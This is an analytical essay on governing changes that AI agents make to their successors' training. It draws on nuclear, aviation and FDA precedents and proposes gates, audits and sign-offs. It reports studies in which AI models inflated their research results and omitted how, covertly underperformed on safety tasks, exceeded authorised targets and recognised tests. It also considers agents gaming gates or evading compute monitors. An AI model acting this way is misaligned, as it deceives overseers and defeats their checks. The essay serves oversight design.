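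The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI agents may find these rules hard to meet. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently comply if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A list of planned changes wouldn't help such an agent comply, because nobody could tell whether it had kept to the list.

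### A gate for agents that edit themselves

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes a design for credit agents that could fit Article 43(4). The agents may edit their harness but not their weights. Every edit must pass a fixed set of tests, called an admission gate, which writes a record before the edit takes effect. A lender could put the list of possible edits and the gate's formula in its technical documentation.

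Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation. An agent flags a company if someone with a worrying record, such as an official listing or bad press, owns at least 25% of it. Then the supervisor reinterprets the rule, for instance by raising the threshold to 40%. The agent now raises too many false alarms and looks for an edit that fixes them.

The gate tries each edit on past cases. It first checks whether the edit reduces the kind of error that prompted it by more than chance would explain. If the edit corrects *b* errors and introduces *c* new ones among *n* cases where that error is possible, the reduction is:

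*g* = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

The edit passes this check if *g* − 1.96 × *SE* is above zero, where *SE* is the typical error in *g*:

*SE* = √[(*b* + *c*) ÷ *n*² − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*³]

The gate also checks for damage. Of the cases that the current harness gets right, the edit may get at most 0.5% wrong.

In one run, the gate rejected the agent's proposal to stop flagging people with an official listing. The edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4 among 4,561 cases, so *g* was 6.2%, with a lower bound of 5.5%. But it also got 864 of 6,696 previously correct cases (12.9%) wrong, because it cleared people the agent should have flagged.

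Akhtyamov ran 90 simulations with each of several checks. An accepted edit counted as harmful if it increased errors on the half of the past cases that the gate never used.

| Check on each edit | Edits proposed | Accepted | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate, with past cases judged by the new rule | 7,449 | 144 | 0 |
| The gate, with past cases judged by the old rule | 8,490 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer visible errors in recent cases | 5,353 | 550 | 309 |

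The visible-errors check did badly because analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cases the agent cleared. An agent that flagged fewer cases therefore seemed to improve. In 49 of the 90 runs, the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

Under the old rule, the gate rejected even the exactly correct fix 470 times. A person therefore has to write the new rule as a program before the agent can adapt to it, and the agent will also adapt to any mistake in that program.

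The gate could also be too strict. One kind of rule change required the agent to work out an owner's stake through a chain of companies. In its most severe version, where 70% of cases involved such chains, random noise in the simulation often pushed the correct fix over the 0.5% limit, and the agent recovered in only five of ten runs. With a limit of 1%, it recovered in all ten.

The harness stayed small, at 151 to 253 characters, because edits could only change a setting or swap one check for another. The agents that Tayebati and colleagues studied wrote their rules in free text, so their harnesses could grow much larger.

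The zero in the table is weak evidence of safety. Both halves of the past cases came from the same source and used the same rule, so an edit that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other. The simulation also used a fixed program as the agent instead of a language model, and the agent's edits came from a random search through a list that included the right answer. Akhtyamov acknowledges these limits, and also that no examiner has reviewed any material the gate produces.

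### Where advance approval breaks down in training

Advance approval works for changes to training if the laboratory can specify both the range of changes and the tests beforehand. Speeding up the data loader is a good candidate, since a program can confirm that the model still receives the same examples in the same order. For many other changes, the range, the tests, or both are hard to specify in advance.

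An agent may learn to pass the tests without making a good change. Suppose a harmful change has a 5% chance of passing, and the agent can submit 20 versions of it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent doesn't have to intend harm to get one through; it only has to keep trying. The credit agents made about 52 proposals for every one the gate accepted, but they searched at random and couldn't learn from the rejections, as a language model could.

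Training can also have unplanned effects. Data meant to improve a model's algebra might also make it better at finding security holes. The FDA can hold a monitor to its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. A laboratory could write a broader plan, such as one that permits any data that improves reasoning, but reviewers would have little idea what they were approving.

A plan is weakest when a change affects the test itself. In an FDA example, the maker of a program that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different standard for the correct answers. The change no longer follows the plan, so it needs a new application. For the same reason, the example laboratory cannot approve most changes to graders in advance.

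In a small experiment at the bank Santander, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026, *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*) had six AI modules judge six designs for a system that lets computers agree even when some are faulty. All six designs met a set of fixed requirements. When any module could veto a design, the modules accepted none. The modules then wrote their own decision procedure and accepted two designs under it.

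The researchers let the modules revise the procedure's settings once. The revision needed votes from at least four of the six modules, outside checks that the fixed requirements still held, a written record and a way to undo it. Five modules voted for it, and the new procedure accepted three designs. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz present this single run only to show that such a revision is feasible. Accepting more designs isn't necessarily an improvement, since averaging the modules' scores would have accepted all six. If the third design had been bad, the modules' votes would have offered little protection, because the same modules had proposed the revision. The fixed requirements and outside checks would have mattered more.

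Held-out tests and expiry dates reduce these problems. A held-out test uses questions that the agents never see, and it reveals less if the agents learn only whether a change passed. The FDA similarly recommends that makers keep test data away from developers and explain how they will prevent bias if they reuse the data. Reviewers can also limit the number of attempts. With two attempts instead of 20, the harmful change above would get through about 10% of the time.

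An expiry date makes reviewers look again at what the plan left out. The FDA's guidance sets no expiry date, and the agency doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed a plan. This approach is more reasonable for a device that reads X-rays than for agents that become more capable every few months, since a new model may get around tests that its predecessor couldn't. A laboratory's plan should end when its agents start running on a new model, even if the plan hasn't reached its expiry date.

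Neither measure helps if nobody thinks of the right test. New questions of the same kind miss the same problems as the old ones, and reviewers can renew a plan without learning anything.

### A plan for one class of the laboratory's changes

Suppose 20 of the 60 data changes that the laboratory evaluates each month are simple filters that remove badly formatted or repetitive conversations. Its independent reviewers could approve this plan:

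> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, agents may add filters that remove conversations from the training data for bad formatting or repetition, without a separate review of each filter. Each filter must be a short program that a person can read. It may remove at most 2% of all conversations and 1% of the examples of refusing harmful requests. All the filters together may remove at most 5% of those examples, counted from the data on 1 January. For each filter, a program that the agents cannot edit trains one small model with the filter and one without it. It then gives both models 1,000 harmful requests that the agents have never seen and that reviewers replace every month. The filter fails if the model trained with it carries out over 20 more requests than the other. Agents learn only whether a filter passed. A filter that fails or exceeds a limit goes to full evaluation, and agents may not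 submit another version under this plan. If two filters fail the test in one month, or the monthly 18,000-attempt test shows a clear rise in harmful requests carried out, the laboratory stops using the plan and reviews every filter added under it. The plan ends early if the agents start running on a new model.

The limits on removed examples provide most of the protection, because a program can count the removed examples exactly. The earlier filter that removed 30% of the refusal examples would go straight to full evaluation. If an agent split that filter into smaller ones that each removed 1%, the sixth would exceed the total limit.

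The test on 1,000 requests is less precise. If the model without the filter carries out 4% of them, a harmless filter will fail about 1% of the time, and a filter that raises the rate to 6.8% will fail about three-quarters of the time. Two harmless filters would fail in the same month, and stop the plan by mistake, less than once in 50 months.

If 18 of the 20 filters pass each month, the plan saves 432 hours of evaluation over three months. If the reviewers spend 120 hours examining the plan, they still gain 312 hours, enough to evaluate 39 other changes. However, the laboratory has to pay for the computing to train two small models per filter.

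The plan could still let a harmful filter through. Conversations in which the assistant admits it doesn't know something tend to be similar, so a filter for repetition might remove many of them. The number of refusal examples would barely change, and the small model would still refuse harmful requests, but the successor might learn to bluff. If someone notices this before the end of March, the reviewers can add a limit for those conversations when they renew the plan.

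## Checking the classification when the developer, or the AI, makes it

The example laboratory exempts 1,800 changes a month, two of which should have gone to prior review. Such misclassifications are hard to prevent because the people who classify a change usually work for whoever wants to make it.

Whoever classifies a change also bears the burden of any review, and faces no consequences for a wrong exemption unless someone finds it. A nuclear operator that decides it needs a licence amendment has to write an application and wait for an answer, and the NRC must give public notice so that people can request a hearing. At the laboratory, a screener can exempt a change in ten minutes, while a full evaluation takes eight hours.

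A screener may make an honest error and exempt a change that needs review. The file is then usually complete but contains a wrong fact or omits an effect, and an auditor can follow the reasoning to the point where it fails. A screener who makes honest errors will also send some harmless changes to review.

In motivated reading, the screener knows the facts but settles every doubtful question in favour of exemption. Each file may look reasonable on its own, so an auditor has to compare many of them. Suppose auditors re-decide 100 borderline cases and find 12 mistakes. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least 11 of them favoured exemption would be 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3%. Such a result would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove a motive, because a screener who doesn't know about one of a change's effects will also tend to exempt it.

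Deliberate evasion means hiding a change or describing it falsely. The file may look better than an accurate one. Investigators usually find the evidence elsewhere, such as in an email or meeting minutes where the same people described the change differently.

### San Onofre

San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, had two working reactors, each with two steam generators. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils separate water around them. The old generators were wearing out, so the operator, Southern California Edison, ordered four new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries for a project expected to cost about $680 million. In 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would install them under Section 50.59. Edison needed licence amendments only for related changes to the plant's technical specifications.

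Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, up from 9,350 in the old ones, and a new design for the bars that limit the tubes' vibration. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reports that Edison's screeners sent three matters to full evaluation, all changes in methods of calculation. The evaluators marked the first seven criteria "N/A" because those concern physical changes, and answered "no" to the eighth. Edison therefore never tested the new design against the first seven criteria.

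On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 began to leak. NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team Report* (2012) notes that eight tubes failed pressure tests, although the generators had been in use for less than one operating cycle. The flow of steam and water had worn more than 100 tubes by making them vibrate and rub against each other. Edison estimated that the leak gave a member of the public at most 0.00005 millirem, against a yearly limit of 100. Edison never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it announced that it would close both permanently.

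The Inspector General compared Edison's screening with the safety analysis report and found at least 14 changes in methods that the screening didn't list. Two NRC branch chiefs reviewed the file at the Inspector General's request and found unsupported conclusions. One also pointed out that Edison had redone analyses to show that the new generators met their requirements. Under the industry's guidance, that alone should have led to a full evaluation of those changes.

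An NRC inspection team had looked at the same file in 2009 and reported no problems. The team had three members and 35 items to review. Two members had qualified as inspectors about 14 months earlier, and the third was still in training. The one assigned to the steam generators remembered spending two or three days on them.

The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 team had been right to accept Edison's classification. The rule doesn't require operators to keep records of what they screen out, and by 2014 the NRC didn't have enough information to tell whether the 14 changes needed evaluation. The acting head of its reactor office said he couldn't conclude whether Edison had needed an amendment.

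The NRC's staff took a firmer view the next year in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). The review explained that inspectors had found Edison's decision not to seek an amendment consistent with the rule. The tubes wore out because of a design error that nobody had recognised, and Section 50.59 isn't meant to verify designs. A separate rule requires operators to have someone other than the original designers check each design, and the NRC cited Edison for breaking it. The agency found only a minor violation of Section 50.59 itself, because Edison had given the wrong justification for changing a computer program. The staff responded to the 14 unlisted changes by proposing to remind operators to list every such change.

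The staff are probably right that better paperwork would not have revealed the design error. But the Inspector General's point about the classification is still valid, because the evidence needed to check it was missing.

NRC officials also disagreed about whether prior review would have prevented the failure. The former head of the regional office called the generators "basically unlicensable". He said reviewers would have questioned a design that allowed the mixture around the tubes to be 95% steam by volume, when no other plant went above 90%. The office's current deputy head thought reviewers would probably have accepted the erroneous output of Edison's model.

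Friends of the Earth's *San Onofre* (2013) cites a 2004 letter in which Edison warned Mitsubishi that design problems could lead to a "disastrous outcome". The group accused Edison of then misrepresenting the generators as a "like-for-like" replacement to avoid a fuller review.

Southern California Edison (2013) replied that the letter showed responsible oversight of its supplier before anyone had completed or approved a design. According to PBS SoCal's *SoCal Edison Responds to Boxer's Charges on San Onofre*, it also denied relying on the like-for-like label, saying it had used the Section 50.59 process. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison rejects Sen. Boxer's claim about San Onofre generators* reports Edison's statement that neither company knew of serious design problems when the generators were installed, and that Mitsubishi had guaranteed them for 20 years. Southern California Edison also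 quoted Mitsubishi's own investigation, which found that Mitsubishi had judged the steam conditions acceptable in its analysis at the time.

A warning in 2004 doesn't show that Edison knew in 2009 that the finished design was bad. The gaps in Edison's file could have come from honest error or from motivated reading, and without the missing records an outsider can't tell which.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

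The Boeing case left much better evidence of motive. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. At first MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could act on a reading from a single sensor.

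A US House committee's investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, includes the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013. Staff had worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration agreed. Boeing also had a contract to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator.

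FAA flight-test staff knew about the extension to low speeds. But according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review from experts at the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In October 2019 they reported that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about MCAS was split among documents that went to different groups, so FAA staff had difficulty seeing what it could do. The experts thought FAA specialists would probably have asked for a special review if they had known the details, because MCAS used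 the stabiliser in a new way. They also criticised the rule for modified aircraft, which let a manufacturer concentrate on the parts it had changed and the areas it judged those changes affected. They recommended evaluating every change as part of the whole aircraft.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about their aircraft, including systems that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilot. The fine for knowingly withholding it is up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical systems. The law also prohibits a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with those employees' work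 for the FAA.

Boeing still employs the people who act for the FAA. But the law now requires the company to disclose certain functions whatever it calls them, so it has less to gain from describing a new function as part of an old one.

### Power stations

Owners of coal-fired power stations often decided for themselves whether a refit was "routine maintenance", an exemption the EPA had left undefined. Owners who chose this label didn't have to ask for a permit, so the EPA might not learn about the work for years.

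In November 1999 the US government sued seven electricity companies over refits dating back as far as the 1980s. One case concerned the Sammis power station in Ohio, whose owner had spent about $136 million on 11 projects between 1984 and 1998 without permits for the resulting emissions. A federal court ruled in August 2003 that the work was not routine. It noted that the company had recorded the projects as capital investments and used them to extend the plant's life. The judge also blamed regulators, calling enforcement at the plant "disastrous". In 2005 the owner agreed to spend about $1.1 billion, mainly on pollution controls, and to pay an $8.5 million penalty.

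The companies argued that similar work was common throughout the industry and that the EPA had tolerated it for decades. This was a serious defence, because less than three weeks after the Sammis ruling, another federal court held in a case against Duke Energy that "routine" should mean routine for the industry, not for the particular plant. When judges disagree about a rule, a company that chose the cheaper reading hasn't necessarily acted in bad faith, but the Sammis accounts suggest that the plant's owner knew the work was more than upkeep.

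Some cases were brought too late. In 2009, the government sued over work done at Illinois plants between 1994 and 1999. An appeals court ruled in 2013 that any violation had happened when construction began, so the five-year limit on claims for penalties had passed. The plants had kept running in the meantime. AI developers replace models much faster than companies replace plants, so an audit ten years late could concern a model many generations old, whose successors had already learned from it.

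### When an AI system is the assessor

Training can give an AI agent an incentive similar to that of a developer who pays for reviews. If the agent scores higher when its changes go ahead, it may learn to describe them in ways that win approval.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested how well models report on their own research. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

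Both models wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Both also presented old ideas as new. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. They found few direct falsehoods, since the problem was mostly what the models left out, but they still had to check every result themselves.

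The same practice could get a harmful change past a safety test. Suppose a change raises the share of harmful requests that the laboratory's model carries out from 4% to 5%. With 1,000 attempts, the typical error in one result is about 0.7 percentage points. If an agent runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest result, that result will average about 3.9%, so the change will seem harmless. A program that the agent can't edit should therefore record every run.

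OpenAI reported a different problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, without saying it had done worse. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. Astra's lower score on the safety version was associated with its ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right.

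Anyone who saw only the safety results might have thought the tasks were hard. OpenAI could see the gap because it had a matched comparison set. A laboratory could run a similar check on an AI screener by giving it the same changes under different descriptions. To reliably detect a difference between 10% and 16%, the laboratory would need about 490 items under each description, or more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

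Newer models behave better in some respects. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra often recognises when someone is testing it, so Apollo Research considered its own tests of the model less informative. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence that the model would classify real changes honestly.

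Classification also takes judgement, which is harder to train than coding because a program can't easily check the answer. In a METR study covered in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

AI systems that screen data rather than changes can also make mistakes. Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

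This evidence comes from tasks other than classifying changes, so it can't show how often an AI screener would be wrong. It does suggest using AI screeners mainly to add caution. The laboratory lets agents flag a change for closer review, but only a person can exempt one. If agents flag 5% of the 1,800 exemptions, a second person can rescreen those 90 changes in 15 hours.

### How many exemptions to audit

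An auditor can take a random sample of exempted changes and decide each one again. If *K* of *N* exemptions are wrong and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong exemption is roughly:

1 − (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)^*K*

The table applies this to the laboratory's 1,800 exemptions, assuming that an auditor recognises every mistake and spends eight hours on each check, as in a full evaluation.

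| Wrong exemptions | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Full-time auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 275 | 14 |
| 10 | about 465 | 23 |
| 5 | about 810 | 41 |
| 2 | about 1,400 | 70 |

Random audits will therefore usually detect a screening process that makes many mistakes, but they can easily miss the errors when there are only a few. If only two exemptions are wrong, 275 checks have a 28% chance of finding at least one. If 275 checks find nothing, the laboratory can be fairly confident that fewer than 18 exemptions are wrong, but there could easily be five.

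Shorter checks need fewer auditors but miss more mistakes. Suppose an auditor spends one hour on each exemption and recognises half the mistakes. The 275 checks would then need fewer than two full-time auditors, but the chance of catching at least one of 18 wrong exemptions would fall from 95% to about 76%.

The NRC's inspections show how few of an operator's decisions such checks can cover. Every three years, inspectors at a plant review 12 to 25 changes that the operator screened out and 6 to 12 full evaluations. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, operators make about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year. At those rates, a plant with two reactors would make 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations between inspections. The 2009 team at San Onofre checked 15 changes that Edison had screened out and eight evaluations, or about 0.5% and 27% of those totals.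 If 1% of the screenings had been wrong, 15 random checks would have had about a one-in-seven chance of finding a mistake.

Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC May I?*, pointed out that inspectors had found dozens of violations in recent years while checking less than 1% of evaluations. He reasoned that each one might represent 99 more among those left unchecked. On the Inspector General's figures, 1% is about right for screenings, but inspectors checked a far larger share of full evaluations. Lochbaum's reasoning also requires a random sample, and NRC inspectors choose what they call a "smart" sample of the changes that could pose the greatest risk. Such a sample can't show how many mistakes there are in the rest, and if operators get those riskier changes wrong most often, his method would overestimate the total.

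If an exemption has a chance *p* of being wrong and would do harm *h* if it were, checking it prevents *p* × *h* of harm on average. To prevent more harm, auditors should start with the exemptions for which that product is largest. Suppose a laboratory has 1,800 exemptions, two of which are wrong. A program puts 200 of them in a high-harm group because they touch the agents' harness, examples of refusing harmful requests, or code that the safety tests also use. One of the wrong exemptions is in this group and would do 50 times as much harm as the other, which is among the remaining 1,600.

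If the laboratory spreads 275 checks randomly over all 1,800 exemptions, it has about a 15% chance of catching each mistake, so it prevents about 15% of the harm on average. If it checks all 200 in the high-harm group and 75 of the others, it prevents about 98%. Both estimates again assume that auditors recognise every mistake they see.

If the program puts the more harmful change in the wrong group, the chance of catching it falls from 15% to less than 5%. The 75 random checks don't solve this, but over time they show whether the low-harm group contains more mistakes than the laboratory expects. The auditors should also set the rules for the grouping, since a team that could move its own changes into the low-harm group would have a reason to do so.

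Inspectors can choose the right change to review and still miss problems with it. In 2009, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors selected the steam generators, but they had too little time and experience to see what was missing from the file. Inspectors and experts told the Inspector General that training and guidance needed to improve, and the leader of the 2009 team said NRC regions interpreted the procedure differently. In 2021, the NRC put into effect a manual chapter meant to make these reviews more consistent. It directs inspectors to learn why the agency originally licensed a plant before judging a change to it.

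### Comparing the countermeasures

Besides auditing, a developer can use separate classifiers, penalties, retained records and protected reporting. Each works better against some causes of misclassification than others.

| Measure | Honest error | Motivated reading | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | They catch it unless they share the blind spot | They have less reason to favour exemption | They miss it if the description they receive is false |
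| Weighted and random audits | Auditors find some of it | Auditors can see that mistakes favour exemption | Auditors find it only if they look beyond the file |
| Penalties | They may discourage people from admitting mistakes | They make review the safer choice in doubtful cases | They deter it if detection is likely |
| Retained records | Auditors can trace the cause | Auditors can compare decisions over time | Investigators can find conflicting accounts |
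| Protected reporting | Colleagues can point it out early | Staff can report pressure to exempt changes | Staff can reveal what the file leaves out |

Separate classifiers have to be independent in practice. San Onofre had a Nuclear Oversight Board that reviewed evaluations under Section 50.59, but it reported to the plant's management. The Boeing employee who agreed to present MCAS as part of an older system was acting for the FAA. A laboratory should keep its classifiers out of the training teams' chain of command and judge them on their accuracy, not on how quickly changes go through. If it uses AI for a second opinion, the model should be different from the one that proposed the change.

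A penalty deters misclassification only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than what the misclassification saves. If 275 of 1,800 exemptions are checked at random, the penalty must be more than six and a half times the saving. If 1% are checked, it must be more than 100 times the saving. At Millstone, the NRC's record fine was less than a third of the saving from starting one refuelling early. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but most of this was compensation to airlines, and the criminal penalty was about $244 million. Staff may hide honest errors if the penalties for them are heavy, so a developer should reserve heavy penalties for concealment and repeated carelessness.

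Penalties are riskier for AI agents. If a laboratory lowers an agent's training score whenever an audit finds a wrong exemption, the agent may learn to classify better, or it may learn to write files that make wrong exemptions harder for auditors to find. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect. It is safer to keep audit results out of training and use them to correct the screening rules or withdraw an agent's permissions.

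Good records take little effort to keep and support all the other measures. Without screening records, nobody could answer the question at San Onofre. An AI developer should keep its reasons for every exemption, the original proposal, and all test runs, including failed ones. It should keep them for at least as long as it uses any successor that the change helped to train.

Even complete records may not contain what a colleague knows. In 1992 Lochbaum and another engineer found a safety problem at a nuclear plant where they worked. The plant's manager, the utility and the NRC ignored them, so they went to Congress, and plants across the country eventually corrected the problem. At Millstone, some engineers feared retaliation for raising concerns. The 2020 aviation law extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. California's frontier AI law protects staff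 whose job includes managing the most serious safety risks, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel for them. An engineer outside those roles might notice that a change was wrongly exempted, so a developer that relies on reporting should offer the same protection to everyone who works on training.

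## Placing the reviews: who decides, how long it takes and what waits

Every change that a threshold sends to prior review takes a reviewer's time and delays whoever proposed it. The delay is long in the nuclear industry, where the NRC normally gives the public 30 days to comment on a licence amendment and 60 days to request a hearing, and has generally aimed to decide most applications within about a year.

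Some operators had withdrawn useful changes to avoid this process. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the threshold before 1999 also made operators seek amendments for many changes with little or no effect on the plant, which took up the NRC's time.

A leading AI developer might train several successors in a year, so its reviews have to be much faster. How fast they can be depends mostly on how many changes arrive and how many people can review them.

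### Twenty changes a month and time for fifteen

The example laboratory's ten reviewers spend all their time on the 200 monthly evaluations, so the laboratory appoints a separate panel of three people for prior review. A review takes 32 hours of the panel's time, so the panel can finish 15 a month. The evaluators send it 20, so the backlog grows by five a month and reaches 60 after a year.

By then, a newly submitted change waits four months for review. The agents propose about 8,000 other changes in that time, so the panel compares the change with a training process that differs from the one it was written for.

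A fourth reviewer would let the panel finish 20 a month, which sounds like enough. But changes arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, and the panel can't use a quiet week to work on changes that nobody has proposed yet. If arrivals and review times vary at random and the panel takes one change at a time, the average number of months from submission to decision is about:

*W* = 1 ÷ (*c* − *a*)

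*c* is the number of reviews the panel can finish in a month, and *a* is the number of changes that arrive in a month. The formula works only if *c* is larger than *a*. If both are 20, the queue never reaches a steady length, and about 17 changes would be waiting after a year, starting from none. At 21 reviews a month, a decision takes a month on average. With five reviewers, who can finish 25, it takes about six days. If the laboratory hired the two extra reviewers only at the end of the year, the panel would need another year to clear the backlog of 60 changes.

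The laboratory could instead raise the threshold, starting by exempting the two changes a month that give agents access to new outside services, which the evaluators send to review only because they can't rule out harm. That leaves 18 reviews a month, and the backlog still reaches 36 after a year. To get down to 15, the laboratory would also have to exempt three of the four changes each month that make a known failure more common or more harmful. Suppose each of those three raises the share of harmful requests that the model carries out by 0.7 percentage points, just above what the laboratory now allows without review. That share would rise from 4% to 10.3% in three months, past the limit of 10%.

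Reviewing changes in batches takes less time. Nine of the 20 changes alter how a grader or test reaches its verdicts, and reviewing them separately takes 288 hours. If the panel can review all nine together in 128 hours, by setting up the comparison only once, three people can finish all 20. But a batch can hide faults. One edit might make a grader miss ten cheating programs while another makes it flag ten honest ones, leaving the total number flagged unchanged. Each change also has to wait for the rest of its batch, and the panel may hesitate to reject one faulty edit if that delays eight good ones.

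The laboratory hires the two extra reviewers. Their salaries are small compared with the cost of training a large model, and the other two remedies either let known harm through or make it harder to see.

### Before training, before research use or before release

A reviewer can hold up a single change, but a developer or regulator can also hold up a whole model. There are three obvious places to do it:

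| Where work waits | What reviewers can examine | What a refusal prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | The plan, the data, the graders and small trial models | A flawed successor, and the cost of training it | Bad behaviour that appears only at full size |
| Before the company uses a new model for research | The finished model | A flawed model helping to build the next one | The previous model continues to do research |
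| Before release | The finished model and the safeguards around it | Harm to customers and the public | The model may already have worked on its successor |

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the American and British AI institutes then assessed models only before external release, and had no way to track models that did research inside a company. In September 2026 a group of advocacy organisations asked the US Senate to close that gap. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

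For change control, release is the weakest of the three review points. Suppose the example laboratory uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. By the time an outside tester finds a flaw, the model's agents will have proposed 6,000 changes to the next model's training.

### Signing off the start of a successor

The start of a successor's training is a natural place for a person to sign off. Such training runs are infrequent and can't easily start by accident, because someone has to commit a great deal of computing to them. All the accepted changes are by then in one set of files, which reviewers can compare with the fixed baseline. If they refuse, the developer loses only some preparation work.

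Ginns and colleagues want human approval at every new generation for a similar reason, to slow the loop. In their proposed design, the AI model doing the research would act only through a gateway that records every action and can block it. One monitoring model from the same company would check every action, and another from a different company would have to approve everything that wasn't routine. Any monitor could freeze a run, but only a person from an external review panel could restart it. The panel would report to a government body, not to the developer. No company has tried the design, but Ginns and colleagues tested it on paper against five hypothetical incidents, and it stopped three before they took effect.

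It makes sense for stopping to be easy and restarting to be difficult, because wrongly letting work continue could do more harm than wrongly stopping it, but false alarms would add up. If a laboratory's agents took 100,000 actions a day and a monitor wrongly froze one in a million, someone from the panel would have to restart the work about three times a month.

Sign-off at the start of training does not cover changes made between generations. If the example laboratory starts a new model every six months, its agents propose 240 changes to their own harness in between, and those can take effect the same day. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without a new training run, as the experiments with insecure code showed. A developer could also avoid sign-off by continuing to train an old model instead of starting a new one.

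An agent might also start a run without asking anyone. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers have tools to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, including for unauthorised training, even when the agents try to evade those tools. Without them, the sign-off covers only the runs people know about.

The laboratory therefore requires a sign-off before each large training run and keeps the reviews of individual changes. It also requires a new sign-off when the computing used to train an old model further since its last sign-off exceeds 5% of the computing used in its original training. This stops agents from avoiding sign-off through a series of small additions, but it wouldn't catch the fine-tuning run on 6,000 examples, so the screening has to.

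### Urgent fixes and rollback

Prior review can do harm when a fault needs fixing at once. Section 50.54(x) of the nuclear rules allows for this by letting an operator depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency, if it must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within the rules. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first, and the plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most.

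Another provision lets the NRC grant an amendment without the usual notice if a plant would otherwise have to shut down. The NRC won't do this if the operator created the emergency by applying too late, so that operators can't get faster approval by delaying their applications.

Suppose an engineer at the example laboratory discovers on a Saturday that a permissions error has let agents read the grader's hidden tests since Tuesday. Withdrawing that access is a change to permissions, so it would normally need a full evaluation. Under an emergency rule modelled on the nuclear one, the senior engineer on duty can withdraw the access and pause the training run immediately. The senior engineer has to tell the review panel within an hour, and the panel reviews the decision within a week.

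The laboratory limits the emergency rule to stopping work, removing access and restoring a version that reviewers have already approved. It doesn't cover new training. If an engineer found a model cheating and added a penalty for it that night, the penalty could hide the problem, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows. Agents may use the rule only to stop their own work.

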